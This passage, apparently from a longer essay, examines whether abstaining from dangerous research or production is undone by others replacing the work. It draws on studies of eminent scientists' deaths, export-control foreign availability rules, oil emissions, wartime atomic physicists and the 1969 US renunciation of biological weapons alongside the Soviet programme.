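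Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. They started with 10,349 leading scientists and found 248 who had died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger, while still active in research. They excluded 136 whose colleagues could have seen the death coming. The remaining 112 had each written papers with an average of 47 other medical school researchers, which gave the study 5,267 pairs of an eminent scientist and a collaborator.

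Azoulay and colleagues matched each researcher whose star collaborator had died with one whose star collaborator was still alive. The matched researchers were at a similar stage of their careers and had published at a similar rate up to the time of the death. Researchers whose star collaborators had died in other years were also similar, but an earlier death might still be affecting their work, so using them as the comparison group would make the loss look too small.

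After a star scientist died, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. The drop was larger among those whose research was closest to the star's. It was no larger among collaborators of stars with good connections to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. These results suggest the collaborators lost a source of ideas they couldn't replace, and not just a useful contact.

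But other people might have taken over the star's work. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) checked for this by studying whole subfields. They used 452 deaths between 1975 and 2003, this time including deaths after a long illness. They defined each subfield with software that groups medical papers by subject, regardless of who wrote or cited them. They compared subfields that had lost a star with similar ones where the star was still alive.

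After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published fewer papers in the subfield, but other scientists published more, by 8.6% on average in Azoulay and colleagues' working paper. Most of the growth came from newcomers to the subfield rather than from the star's established competitors. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star. Fewer outsiders entered when the star's close collaborators controlled access to funding or journals.

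The 8.6% is a percentage of what the other scientists were already publishing, so it isn't a replacement rate. If they had been publishing 100 papers a year, they would now publish 8.6 more. That would more than make up for the loss if the star and the collaborators published 5 fewer papers a year, but it would replace only 43% of the loss if they published 20 fewer.

The newcomers also did not simply continue the star's work. Someone who abstains to stop one line of research could therefore succeed even if the field as a whole grows. A leading figure's departure may also open the field to people with better ideas, which would work against an abstainer who hoped to slow the field down.

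A scientist's death has none of the side effects that Glover saw in a principled refusal, and rivals may react differently to a boycott than to a death. Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where research needs so much specialised equipment that a few large teams do most of it. Frontier AI research is similar.

### Tracing cases and asking experts

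When there are too few cases for statistics, researchers can study a single case in detail. They list what a potential replacement would have needed, such as money, materials, skilled people and a reason to act, and then look for evidence that it had them. If it lacked even one of these, that may be enough to rule out replacement by a given date. A finished prototype in a rival's laboratory is good evidence for replacement, though the rival may have had no plan to use it.

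The best evidence usually dates from before anyone knew how things would turn out. Memoirs are less reliable, especially when the writer wants to justify what they did. Secret programmes cause mistakes because people at the time may have feared a rival that didn't exist or missed one that did. Researchers can ask several experts to estimate the replacement rate separately, but the estimates aren't independent if the experts all rely on the same histories or rumours.

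American export-control law contains a formal version of this exercise. The government restricts the sale of some goods because they could help another country's armed forces. Exporters often reply that foreign companies sell the same thing, so the restriction only costs them business. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, officials must establish four things before accepting this argument:

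- The other country makes the item itself or can get it from a third country.
- The source is outside American jurisdiction.
- There is enough of it to make the American restriction ineffective.
- The quality is comparable, including how well the item performs, how long it lasts and how easy it is to maintain.

For countries such as China and Russia, "enough" means enough to meet their military needs, so American exports would add little. Exporters can submit foreign catalogues, trade articles, photographs and eyewitness statements, and officials can add intelligence reports. When an exporter requests the assessment, the government has four months to decide.

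In 2014, an association of semiconductor equipment companies asked the bureau to assess a type of plasma etching machine used to make computer chips. Officials consulted other agencies and exporters, then visited a manufacturer of such machines in China and a chip factory there that used a Chinese-made one. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2015), they found that China could already get enough comparable machines from its own industry. The government therefore proposed that the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, remove the control on these machines.

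That was good evidence that China had an alternative source of these machines in 2015, but it didn't establish whether China had one for other chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added new controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment, among other measures.

The test is useful for replaceability arguments because it requires more than an exporter's claim that someone else will make the sale. The exporter must name an alternative supplier, show how much that supplier can produce and compare the products. But the test gives only a yes or no, and the break-even formula needs a rate. A foreign supplier that could meet half of the demand might fail the test and still replace half of the lost sales.

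The result also depends on who provides the evidence. Exporters have the information and the motive to submit it, but they gain if the government agrees with them. Few seem to use the procedure. *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, an undated notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, estimates that there would be only two respondents and that each would need about 255 hours.

The law treats replacement as something that can be changed. If removing a restriction would harm national security, the president can keep it even when foreign suppliers exist, but must then negotiate with those suppliers' governments to cut off the foreign supply. An abstainer may likewise be able to lower the replacement rate by persuading others to hold back, although a company has fewer ways to do this than a superpower.

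### Unaffected comparisons and measures of care

All five methods need evidence of what happens when nobody leaves, and it has to come from people or places that the exit didn't affect. The most similar cases are often the least suitable, because a rival laboratory that uses the same methods and hires the same kind of people is also the most likely to take over the work. A more distant field is less likely to be affected, but researchers have less reason to expect it to develop in the same way. Researchers who trace a single case have the same problem, since a rival may change its plans as soon as it hears that a competitor might leave.

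Researchers need to measure care as well as output. Counts of papers, patents and barrels of oil can help to estimate r, but the break-even formula also includes the harm each unit does. For oil, that harm is unusually well documented. Prest and colleagues had emissions data for 586 oil and gas fields, so they could estimate both how much oil others would produce and how polluting it would be.

Oil from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of greenhouse gas emissions per barrel, measured as carbon dioxide. Prest and colleagues estimated that leaving a barrel in the ground would reduce global emissions by about 280 kilograms if other oil sands supplied the replacement. That implies a replacement rate of about 57%. If the replacement came from a typical mix of oil fields, which are less polluting, the reduction would be about 350 kilograms. At a replacement rate of 57%, abstaining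 would increase emissions only if the replacement oil were at least 1.75 times as polluting as the oil left in the ground.

Cutting production reduced emissions in nearly 99% of 1.53 million simulations across all the combinations tested. The exceptions generally involved unlikely substitutions, such as oil sands replacing only light oil. But other industries may have larger differences between producers. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) describes how a climate policy can cause more than a tonne of new emissions abroad for every tonne it prevents at home. This can happen even if producers abroad replace no more than the production that was cut. If a factory moves to a country where the same production causes twice the emissions, r is 100%, but emissions double.

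Few dangerous technologies have a measure of each producer's harm comparable to an emissions figure. Citation counts show whether other scientists found a paper useful, but not whether publishing it was safe. A foreign machine can match an American one technically even if its owner uses it for something worse. Researchers usually have to judge how careful a rival is from its past conduct, its safety rules and whether anyone enforces them. They may therefore be able to estimate fairly well how much work others would take over, but only roughly how much more harm it would do.

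## Atomic physicists, 1939 to 1945

The physicists who first realised that an atomic bomb might be possible had to guess how far their rivals had got, and they often guessed wrong. A few tried abstaining, either by keeping results out of the journals or, in one case, by leaving the bomb project while it was still running. Historians have since studied the records of both sides, so we can compare what the physicists feared with what their rivals were doing.

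### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split when neutrons hit them, a process physicists named fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms and start a chain reaction, which might power an electricity plant or a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. On 2 February 1939 he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, who led a nuclear physics team in Paris. He warned that bombs might be possible and said he might later send a cable about keeping results secret. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, reconstructs what happened next from letters and interviews. Two days after Szilard wrote, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear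 physicist at Columbia University, sent Joliot a letter about his own fission research that didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi, Szilard and others at Columbia had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to wait. At the end of the month, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but the journals wouldn't print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists and a rival team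 in Washington agreed to help.

Joliot cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now". He believed in open science, and he needed to be first to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, which as far as he knew only two refugees backed. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington team had found the crucial neutrons, so the secret seemed to be out.

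Joliot relied on the first premise of the replaceability argument, that others would do it anyway, but the premise was weaker than he thought. He believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question. According to Weart, only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment, and its members were offering to wait. Paris and Columbia had made the discovery almost simultaneously, so Joliot would have gained nothing by holding back alone. If both groups had kept quiet, the delay would have depended on when a third group measured the neutrons, and nobody knows when that would have been.

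On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concluded that the French results had set off official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. Harteck's motive was partly the same as Joliot's. Popp and de Klerk's 2023 paper *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* reports his later explanation that German science had no funding in those days.

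### Self-censorship in America

Once war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States carried on. In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper, which calculated that a reactor would probably work. That spring he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard this time and the result stayed secret.

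In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that ordinary uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could also undergo fission. This was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest way to make a bomb. He agreed to delay publication. But in June, two physicists at Berkeley who hadn't seen the connection with weapons published their discovery of the first step in the process.

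The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee that screened papers on fission for the journals. Within weeks, American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive fission research, with no government involvement. Breit's scheme dealt with two of the worries that had put Joliot off. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates, so their authors would still get credit for being first. And because the journal editors took part, a physicist who held back a result had less reason to fear that a competitor would print it. The war had also changed people's minds. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

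### The graphite that Germany didn't use

The carbon measurement became the best-known example of a secret that may have changed the war. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main choices were heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, measuring its absorption at 3.0 millibarns.

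In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg ran a similar test on graphite from Siemens. After subtracting the effect of impurities, they got 7.5 millibarns for carbon, give or take 1. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and German physicists concentrated on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought that if Fermi's figure had appeared in print, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed". Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, also blamed Bothe after the war.

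Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, tell a different story. They went back to the wartime reports and simulated Bothe's experiment on a computer. Heisenberg had said that air between the graphite blocks spoiled the result, but Park and colleagues found that it made no real difference. The problem was boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can ruin graphite for use in a reactor. Here are their corrected figures, which express all the impurities as the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons:

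| Material | Absorption (millibarns) | Impurities (boron equivalent, parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer graphite, made from purer coke | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| American reactor graphite (AGOT) | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | None |

Bothe's figure for carbon was much too high, partly because he didn't realise that boron escapes when graphite burns and so was missing from the ash he tested. But he was right that the graphite available in Germany was impractical for a reactor.

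The Americans almost gave up on graphite too. Park and colleagues think Fermi got such a low figure by mistake, since a repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Manufacturers told Szilard that they couldn't easily remove the boron, and by February 1941 he thought other moderators looked more promising. In the winter of 1941–42, physicists visited the Speer company in Pennsylvania, which was making graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke. In May 1942, a test pile of Speer graphite and uranium came very close to sustaining a chain reaction. The government gave graphite production its highest wartime priority, and Fermi's team started the first reactor that December in Chicago.

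Keeping Fermi's figure secret probably did little to hinder the German project. Publishing it would have given German physicists a reason to doubt Bothe's, but Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron only a few months after Bothe's experiment, and German Army officials knew about it when they ruled out graphite in February 1942. They thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Siemens had made its best graphite from imported American coke, but those imports ended in January 1940, before Fermi and Anderson made their measurement, and German steelmakers were desperately short of coke.

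### Why Germany had no bomb

Germany's leaders never attempted a bomb programme on the scale required. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) used the costs and staffing of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, to estimate what a German one would have needed. They concluded that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, but might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an all-out effort by about mid-1940.

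This estimate helps the case for secrecy, because Turner's paper and the carbon measurement both concerned plutonium production and dated from that spring. But the German project had fewer than 100 people, spread over 22 institutes, and cost about 10 million marks from 1939 to 1945. Popp and de Klerk put that cost at a thousandth of American spending. Germany had the money, since it spent 200 times as much on the V-2 rocket. In early 1942 the Army withdrew from the uranium project because the work would not produce a weapon soon, and in June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, concluded that no bomb would be ready during the war.

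The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, published a history of Szilard's efforts by the researcher Katja Grace. MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015), says that Szilard probably slowed the German project "in expectation" but may have made little difference, because Germany was far behind for other reasons. Both parts of that judgement seem right. Nobody in 1940 could have known that Germany would not make a serious attempt, and keeping a few papers out of print was a precaution with little downside.

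Historians still disagree about whether the German scientists were abstaining. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the project, thinks they made as much progress as they could with what they had. Popp and de Klerk argue that they avoided success on purpose, so as not to interest the Nazi leadership in a bomb. If so, their abstention was the most effective of the war, since nobody took their place. But much of the evidence for this is what the scientists didn't do, and a small, poorly funded project wouldn't have done most of it either. British officers secretly recorded ten of the scientists hearing the news of Hiroshima, and the transcripts show that the scientists knew remarkably little about how a bomb worked. They can hardly have been hiding a design, though they may have preferred not to look for one.

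### The fear of a German bomb

Allied physicists knew almost none of this. Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 because they feared a German bomb, although the historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the letter had much effect. He told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the turning point came in 1941, when British scientists reported that the United States could probably build a bomb without great difficulty.

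In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He had assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own and had started earlier. His warning was probably sincere, but it also supported his request to speed up the American programme. That same month, Speer was reaching the opposite conclusion about Germany's prospects.

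The physicists' argument differed from the older chemist's, which was that a worse person would take the job if George refused it. German scientists might have built a bomb whether or not the Americans did, and the point of an Allied bomb was to deter Hitler from using his. On this reasoning, even a small chance of a German bomb could justify building an Allied one. Suppose that an unopposed German bomb would have done 100 times as much harm as building an Allied one, and that an Allied bomb would certainly have deterred its use. Building the Allied bomb would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a German one was more than 1%. Compton's fear was therefore a reasonable ground for starting the project, even though it turned out to be wrong.

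But a fear that justifies action at such low odds is hard to disprove. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. It had a spy in German scientific publishing, it could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and it saw no sign of the industrial plants that a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but replied in January 1944 that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion" as long as any real possibility remained.

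Better evidence came from Alsos, an American mission of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize German laboratories, documents and researchers. In November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from the mission's findings in Strasbourg and elsewhere that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. Groves wasn't fully convinced until the following spring. Heisenberg's team built the last German reactor in a cave, with 664 uranium cubes hanging in heavy water. According to Physics Today's *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube*, the reactor never sustained a chain reaction, which Fermi's reactor had done in 1942.

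The Americans had greatly overestimated Germany. They had judged it by its excellent scientists, but it was short of pure materials, factories and political interest. The people who made the estimates were also running or promoting the American project, and for them it was safer to overestimate Germany than to underestimate it. Erring in that direction is sensible at the start of a project, but it becomes a problem if nobody says what evidence would be enough to stop.

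### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, did stop working on the bomb. He had begun in Liverpool in 1939 under James Chadwick, because he feared that German scientists would build one, and he moved to the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico in early 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. He also noticed how long the work was taking the Americans and reasoned that the Germans were unlikely to finish first. Late that year, Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

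He later told Jeremy Bernstein, who wrote about their correspondence in The New York Review of Books (2005), that he made his decision because of the intelligence about Germany. His reasoning matches the test that Gardner's argument suggests, that someone who takes part only because of a worse actor should stop when that actor is gone.

But Rotblat may not have left entirely by choice. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, summarises the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that he was partly pushed out. Groves was worried about foreigners taking secrets home, and Chadwick wanted to avoid a quarrel over foreign citizens in the British team. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen, and his wife was trapped in Poland. He admitted in 1985 that he had left personal matters out of his account and that they were not unimportant. The evidence about his motives comes mainly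 from statements he made decades later.

His departure had no visible effect on the project. The workforce had peaked at about 125,000 that year, and the first bomb was ready to test seven months after he left. He couldn't set an example either, because security officers made him promise not to tell his colleagues why he was going. He told them he was worried about his wife.

Rotblat's work had probably mattered more in Liverpool, where few people were studying the problem. According to the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, experiments there contributed to the British report of 1941 that helped persuade the Americans to go ahead. A physicist who wanted to delay the bomb could have done more by abstaining in 1940 than in 1944, but in 1940 he still had good reason to fear Germany.

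Hardly anyone else left, and Rotblat thought this was because most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Those with qualms most often said that they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and would join the debate after the test. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Secrecy may also have played a part. The historian Stan Norris, in a comment on Wellerstein's article, said that Groves tried to limit news of the Alsos findings to keep the scientists working.

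Some who stayed tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a group at the Chicago laboratory that included Szilard urged the government not to use it against civilians. This appeal and a later petition by Szilard failed, so these scientists had no more control over the outcome than Rotblat, who had left.

### What Rotblat did next

After the war, according to Brown, Rotblat still taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British bomb. But he moved his own research to the medical uses of radiation, and in 1949 he became a professor at a London hospital's medical college. He also helped to found an association of British atomic scientists and sent an exhibition about nuclear energy around the country by train.

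In 1955 Rotblat signed a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein that warned of the dangers of nuclear war. Russell asked him to chair the press conference because, according to Rotblat's article *The Early Days of Pugwash* in Physics Today, he was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Two years later he helped bring 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to the Canadian village of Pugwash. The meeting grew into a series of conferences on nuclear weapons and disarmament, for which he received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

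Glover expected that a scientist who refused on principle would be free to campaign without hypocrisy, and Rotblat was. But Rotblat's authority in 1955 came from having worked on the bomb, since the public apparently didn't learn until 1985 why he had left. Even then, he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

### Withholding knowledge and withholding labour

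The few people who first learn a result may be able to keep it from everyone else by not publishing it. In 1939, two groups could have withheld the first measurements of fission neutrons, but the plan failed because one group refused. A scientist who refuses to work on a project doesn't need anyone else to cooperate, but a large project can easily replace one person's work.

These two kinds of abstention also affect different sides. American physicists kept Turner's prediction and the carbon measurement from Germany but went on using them, so their secrecy did not slow the American bomb. Rotblat withdrew his labour from the American project, which had no effect on the German one. If he had left in 1942, when he still feared Hitler would win the race, he would have weakened the side he wanted to win.

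Secrecy also outlasted its founders' purpose. Wellerstein told Grace that the people who built the early system had expected it to be temporary, but that Szilard's campaign led to the physicists' own censorship and then to the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project. By late 1944, military secrecy kept Rotblat from telling his colleagues that the danger they had come to Los Alamos to counter no longer existed.

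## The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969

Unlike Rotblat, who had to keep quiet about why he was leaving, a government can give up a weapon publicly. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would stop making biological weapons, which are designed to spread disease, and would destroy its stockpile. No treaty required this, and the Soviet Union had not promised to do the same. Two years later, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a huge expansion of its own programme.

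Whether the United States left the field to a less careful country by giving up biological weapons depends on what the Soviet Union would have done if the American programme had continued.

### What Nixon gave up

In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), since published by the US State Department, Nixon renounced all biological warfare, including the use of diseases meant to incapacitate people without killing them. American scientists could still work on defences, such as immunisation, and could study offensive methods as far as necessary to know what to defend against. In early 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

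Nixon treated chemical weapons differently. The United States promised not to use them first but kept its stocks to deter a chemical attack or retaliate against one. The promise did not cover tear gas or herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam.

The Pentagon had argued that the country needed these weapons to match the Soviet Union, according to Time's *Defense*, a report from the week after the announcement. Nixon rejected that argument for biological weapons. His administration thought they had little military use, and the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

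In September 1969 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson sent a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. As the New York Review of Books summarises it, Meselson argued that an American programme would pioneer a technology that would leak out, and other states could then copy it. If he was right, the argument for taking part fails on its third premise, because the careful participant makes the careless ones more dangerous.

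Jonathan Tucker of the Monterey Institute of International Studies, who traced the decision in *A Farewell to Germs*, suggested two other motives in "Biological warfare", a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. American planners feared that poorer countries would want biological weapons as a cheap answer to nuclear ones. By giving up biological weapons, Nixon could imply that they weren't worth having, although secret American trials had shown how deadly they could be. He was also under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam. He therefore lost little by renouncing the weapons, and a company deciding whether to give up its main product would face a much harder choice.

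### A treaty without inspections

Britain had already given up its own biological weapons, probably in the late 1950s, but hadn't announced it. In the summer of 1969 it proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. Nixon (1969) supported the proposal, provided that the treaty included "necessary safeguards".

The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons until 1971, then dropped its opposition and negotiated the final wording with the United States. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the British draft had banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but that the two superpowers removed both provisions.

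Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union declared when it ratified the convention that it had no such weapons. The convention formally bound both countries to the ban that the United States had already imposed on itself, but neither could check whether the other was complying.

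### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet leadership had approved an expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, about four months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It set up a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which did some ordinary medical and industrial work as cover. Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran 40 to 50 research and production sites. At one institute with 4,200 employees, only 30 were cleared to know that the work was offensive. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

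The Soviet biological weapons programme was by far the largest that any country has ever had. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published the standard history of it in 2012. They interviewed about a dozen of the programme's former scientists, according to the Federation of American Scientists' review, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, after workers removed a filter and failed to replace it. Soviet officials said that people had fallen ill from eating contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) concluded that the anthrax came from the plant, because most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of it and farm animals had died further along the same line.

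Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* puts the death toll at 68 or more. Nobody knows the true figure, because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

The accident and the cover-up are evidence that the Soviet programme was careless, as the replaceability argument requires, but they don't do much to show that American restraint was to blame, because the plant's first staff started work in 1949, twenty years before Nixon's announcement. Later decisions may still have affected how much anthrax the plant was making in 1979.

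### Why the Soviet programme grew

Soviet work on biological weapons began in 1928 with a secret decree. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) describes how the Soviet programme later drew on foreign ones, including the American programme. Some former Soviet scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s mainly because of a book and an article by Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on the American programme during the war. In August 1967 another secret decree reviewed the evidence of American chemical and biological work and called for matching preparations. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, found a reference to this decree in an archive index but could not obtain the text.

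By the late 1960s the Soviet programme had stalled. One of its scientists, Igor Domaradskij, recalled that the military command considered closing it. Some officers thought that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and Zilinskas thinks that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case.

The Soviet programme survived partly thanks to General Yefim Smirnov, who had run it since the 1950s, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet biology was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had persuaded Stalin to suppress genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up with the West. He reportedly said that the party leadership would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but several of his former colleagues said that the weapons themselves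 didn't interest him.

The Soviet military had its own reasons to agree. It believed it was behind the United States in nuclear forces, and it usually tried to copy new American technology. It also worried about China after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. One senior general recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West.

None of these motives depended on an American withdrawal. But Leitenberg's slides for a talk at the University of Maryland (2013) include another possibility, that Soviet leaders saw the closure of the American programme as a chance to gain an advantage nobody could match. This is the strongest case against Nixon's decision. It holds only if Soviet leaders believed the Americans had really stopped, and many Soviet officials seem to have believed they had not.

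### Why Soviet officials disbelieved the renunciation

The Americans did a lot to prove that they had stopped. Journalists watched them destroy the stocks, and the army began to hand over its main laboratories for cancer research. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited the former weapons buildings with three colleagues, but he complained that the visit was superficial.

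Even if a laboratory was empty, its work could have moved elsewhere. Smirnov probably argued that the Pentagon had passed it to private companies and universities, which was hard to disprove because the United States still allowed defensive research. In 1970 a US Army journal also published an article about hypothetical new biological weapons. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea.

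The KGB told scientists in the programme that the United States was still making biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. According to Leitenberg, the KGB never showed the Biopreparat scientists any evidence. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services must have known the truth but had no need to share it with the people below them. Exaggerated reports of American strength also helped the military get money for new weapons.

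Some Soviet officials probably sincerely doubted that the United States had given up its biological weapons, while others probably found the doubt convenient. The people who ran the Soviet programme would have lost their budgets if everyone had accepted that the American threat was gone. As late as May 1990, Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev a secret memorandum on the Soviet programme that still accused the United States of having one.

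### The deception operation

The US government had helped to spread the false story. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army used double agents to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. The operation continued after Nixon's announcement, with messages now claiming that the United States had kept a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until 1971, and the operation stopped in the middle of that year.

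Stopping the deception did not undo the damage, because the Americans could hardly tell Soviet intelligence that the earlier reports were false without exposing their agents, and a sudden denial might have looked like another trick. The reports had also arrived at a bad time, since Ovchinnikov is thought to have written his proposal to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971.

Historians disagree about how much difference the operation made, and Leitenberg's emphasis has changed. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported that his book with Zilinskas calls the operation "a horrendous mistake" and suggests that it may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded that the operation did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers he had seen never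 mentioned it, and none of the people he interviewed had heard of it.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds. The papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, and the scientists would not normally have known where intelligence reports came from. The records from 1969 to 1971 are still secret. But Soviet officials had enough other reasons to distrust the United States that the expansion could easily have gone ahead without the operation. The two claims are also compatible, because the false reports may have affected how much anthrax the Soviet Union made without affecting whether it cheated.

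### If the United States had carried on

Comparing Soviet work before and after the American exit would exaggerate how much American work it replaced. Suppose the United States gave up 100 units of work and Soviet work then grew from 100 units to 200. The replacement rate appears to be 100%. But if the Soviet programme would have reached 180 units anyway, only 20 of the added units replaced American work, and the rate is 20%. If a continuing American programme would have pushed Soviet work to 220 units, the American exit reduced Soviet work by 20 units.

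The last case is possible because the Soviet programme copied so much from the American one. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme before 1969. Had the American programme continued, Ovchinnikov could have pointed to a real threat and Soviet scientists would have had more to copy. Some copying continued after the renunciation, however. In the 1970s the US government declassified many technical papers from its old programme, and Soviet weapons designers appear to have used them.

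Chemical weapons, which the United States kept, offer a rough comparison. A senior Soviet general, Andrian Danilevich, later said that his country could not concede superiority to the Americans in chemical weapons and had matched all their means. The Soviet Union therefore built up its chemical weapons as well as the biological weapons that the Americans had given up. The two kinds of weapon differ too much to estimate a replacement rate from this comparison, but keeping American biological weapons probably would not have held the Soviet Union back.

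### If inspectors had been able to check

The British draft would have made cheating riskier, but the Soviet Union might have refused to sign it. A refusal would at least have warned other countries. Instead, the Soviet Union signed the final treaty and secretly broke it for more than 14 years before a defector exposed the violations.

The best evidence that inspections would have mattered comes from 1986, when governments were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. Soviet leaders expected the ban to bring foreign inspectors to their sites, and that November they began to discuss destroying their biological stockpiles and the machinery for filling weapons. But they planned to keep the research, and the military delayed the destruction until late 1989.

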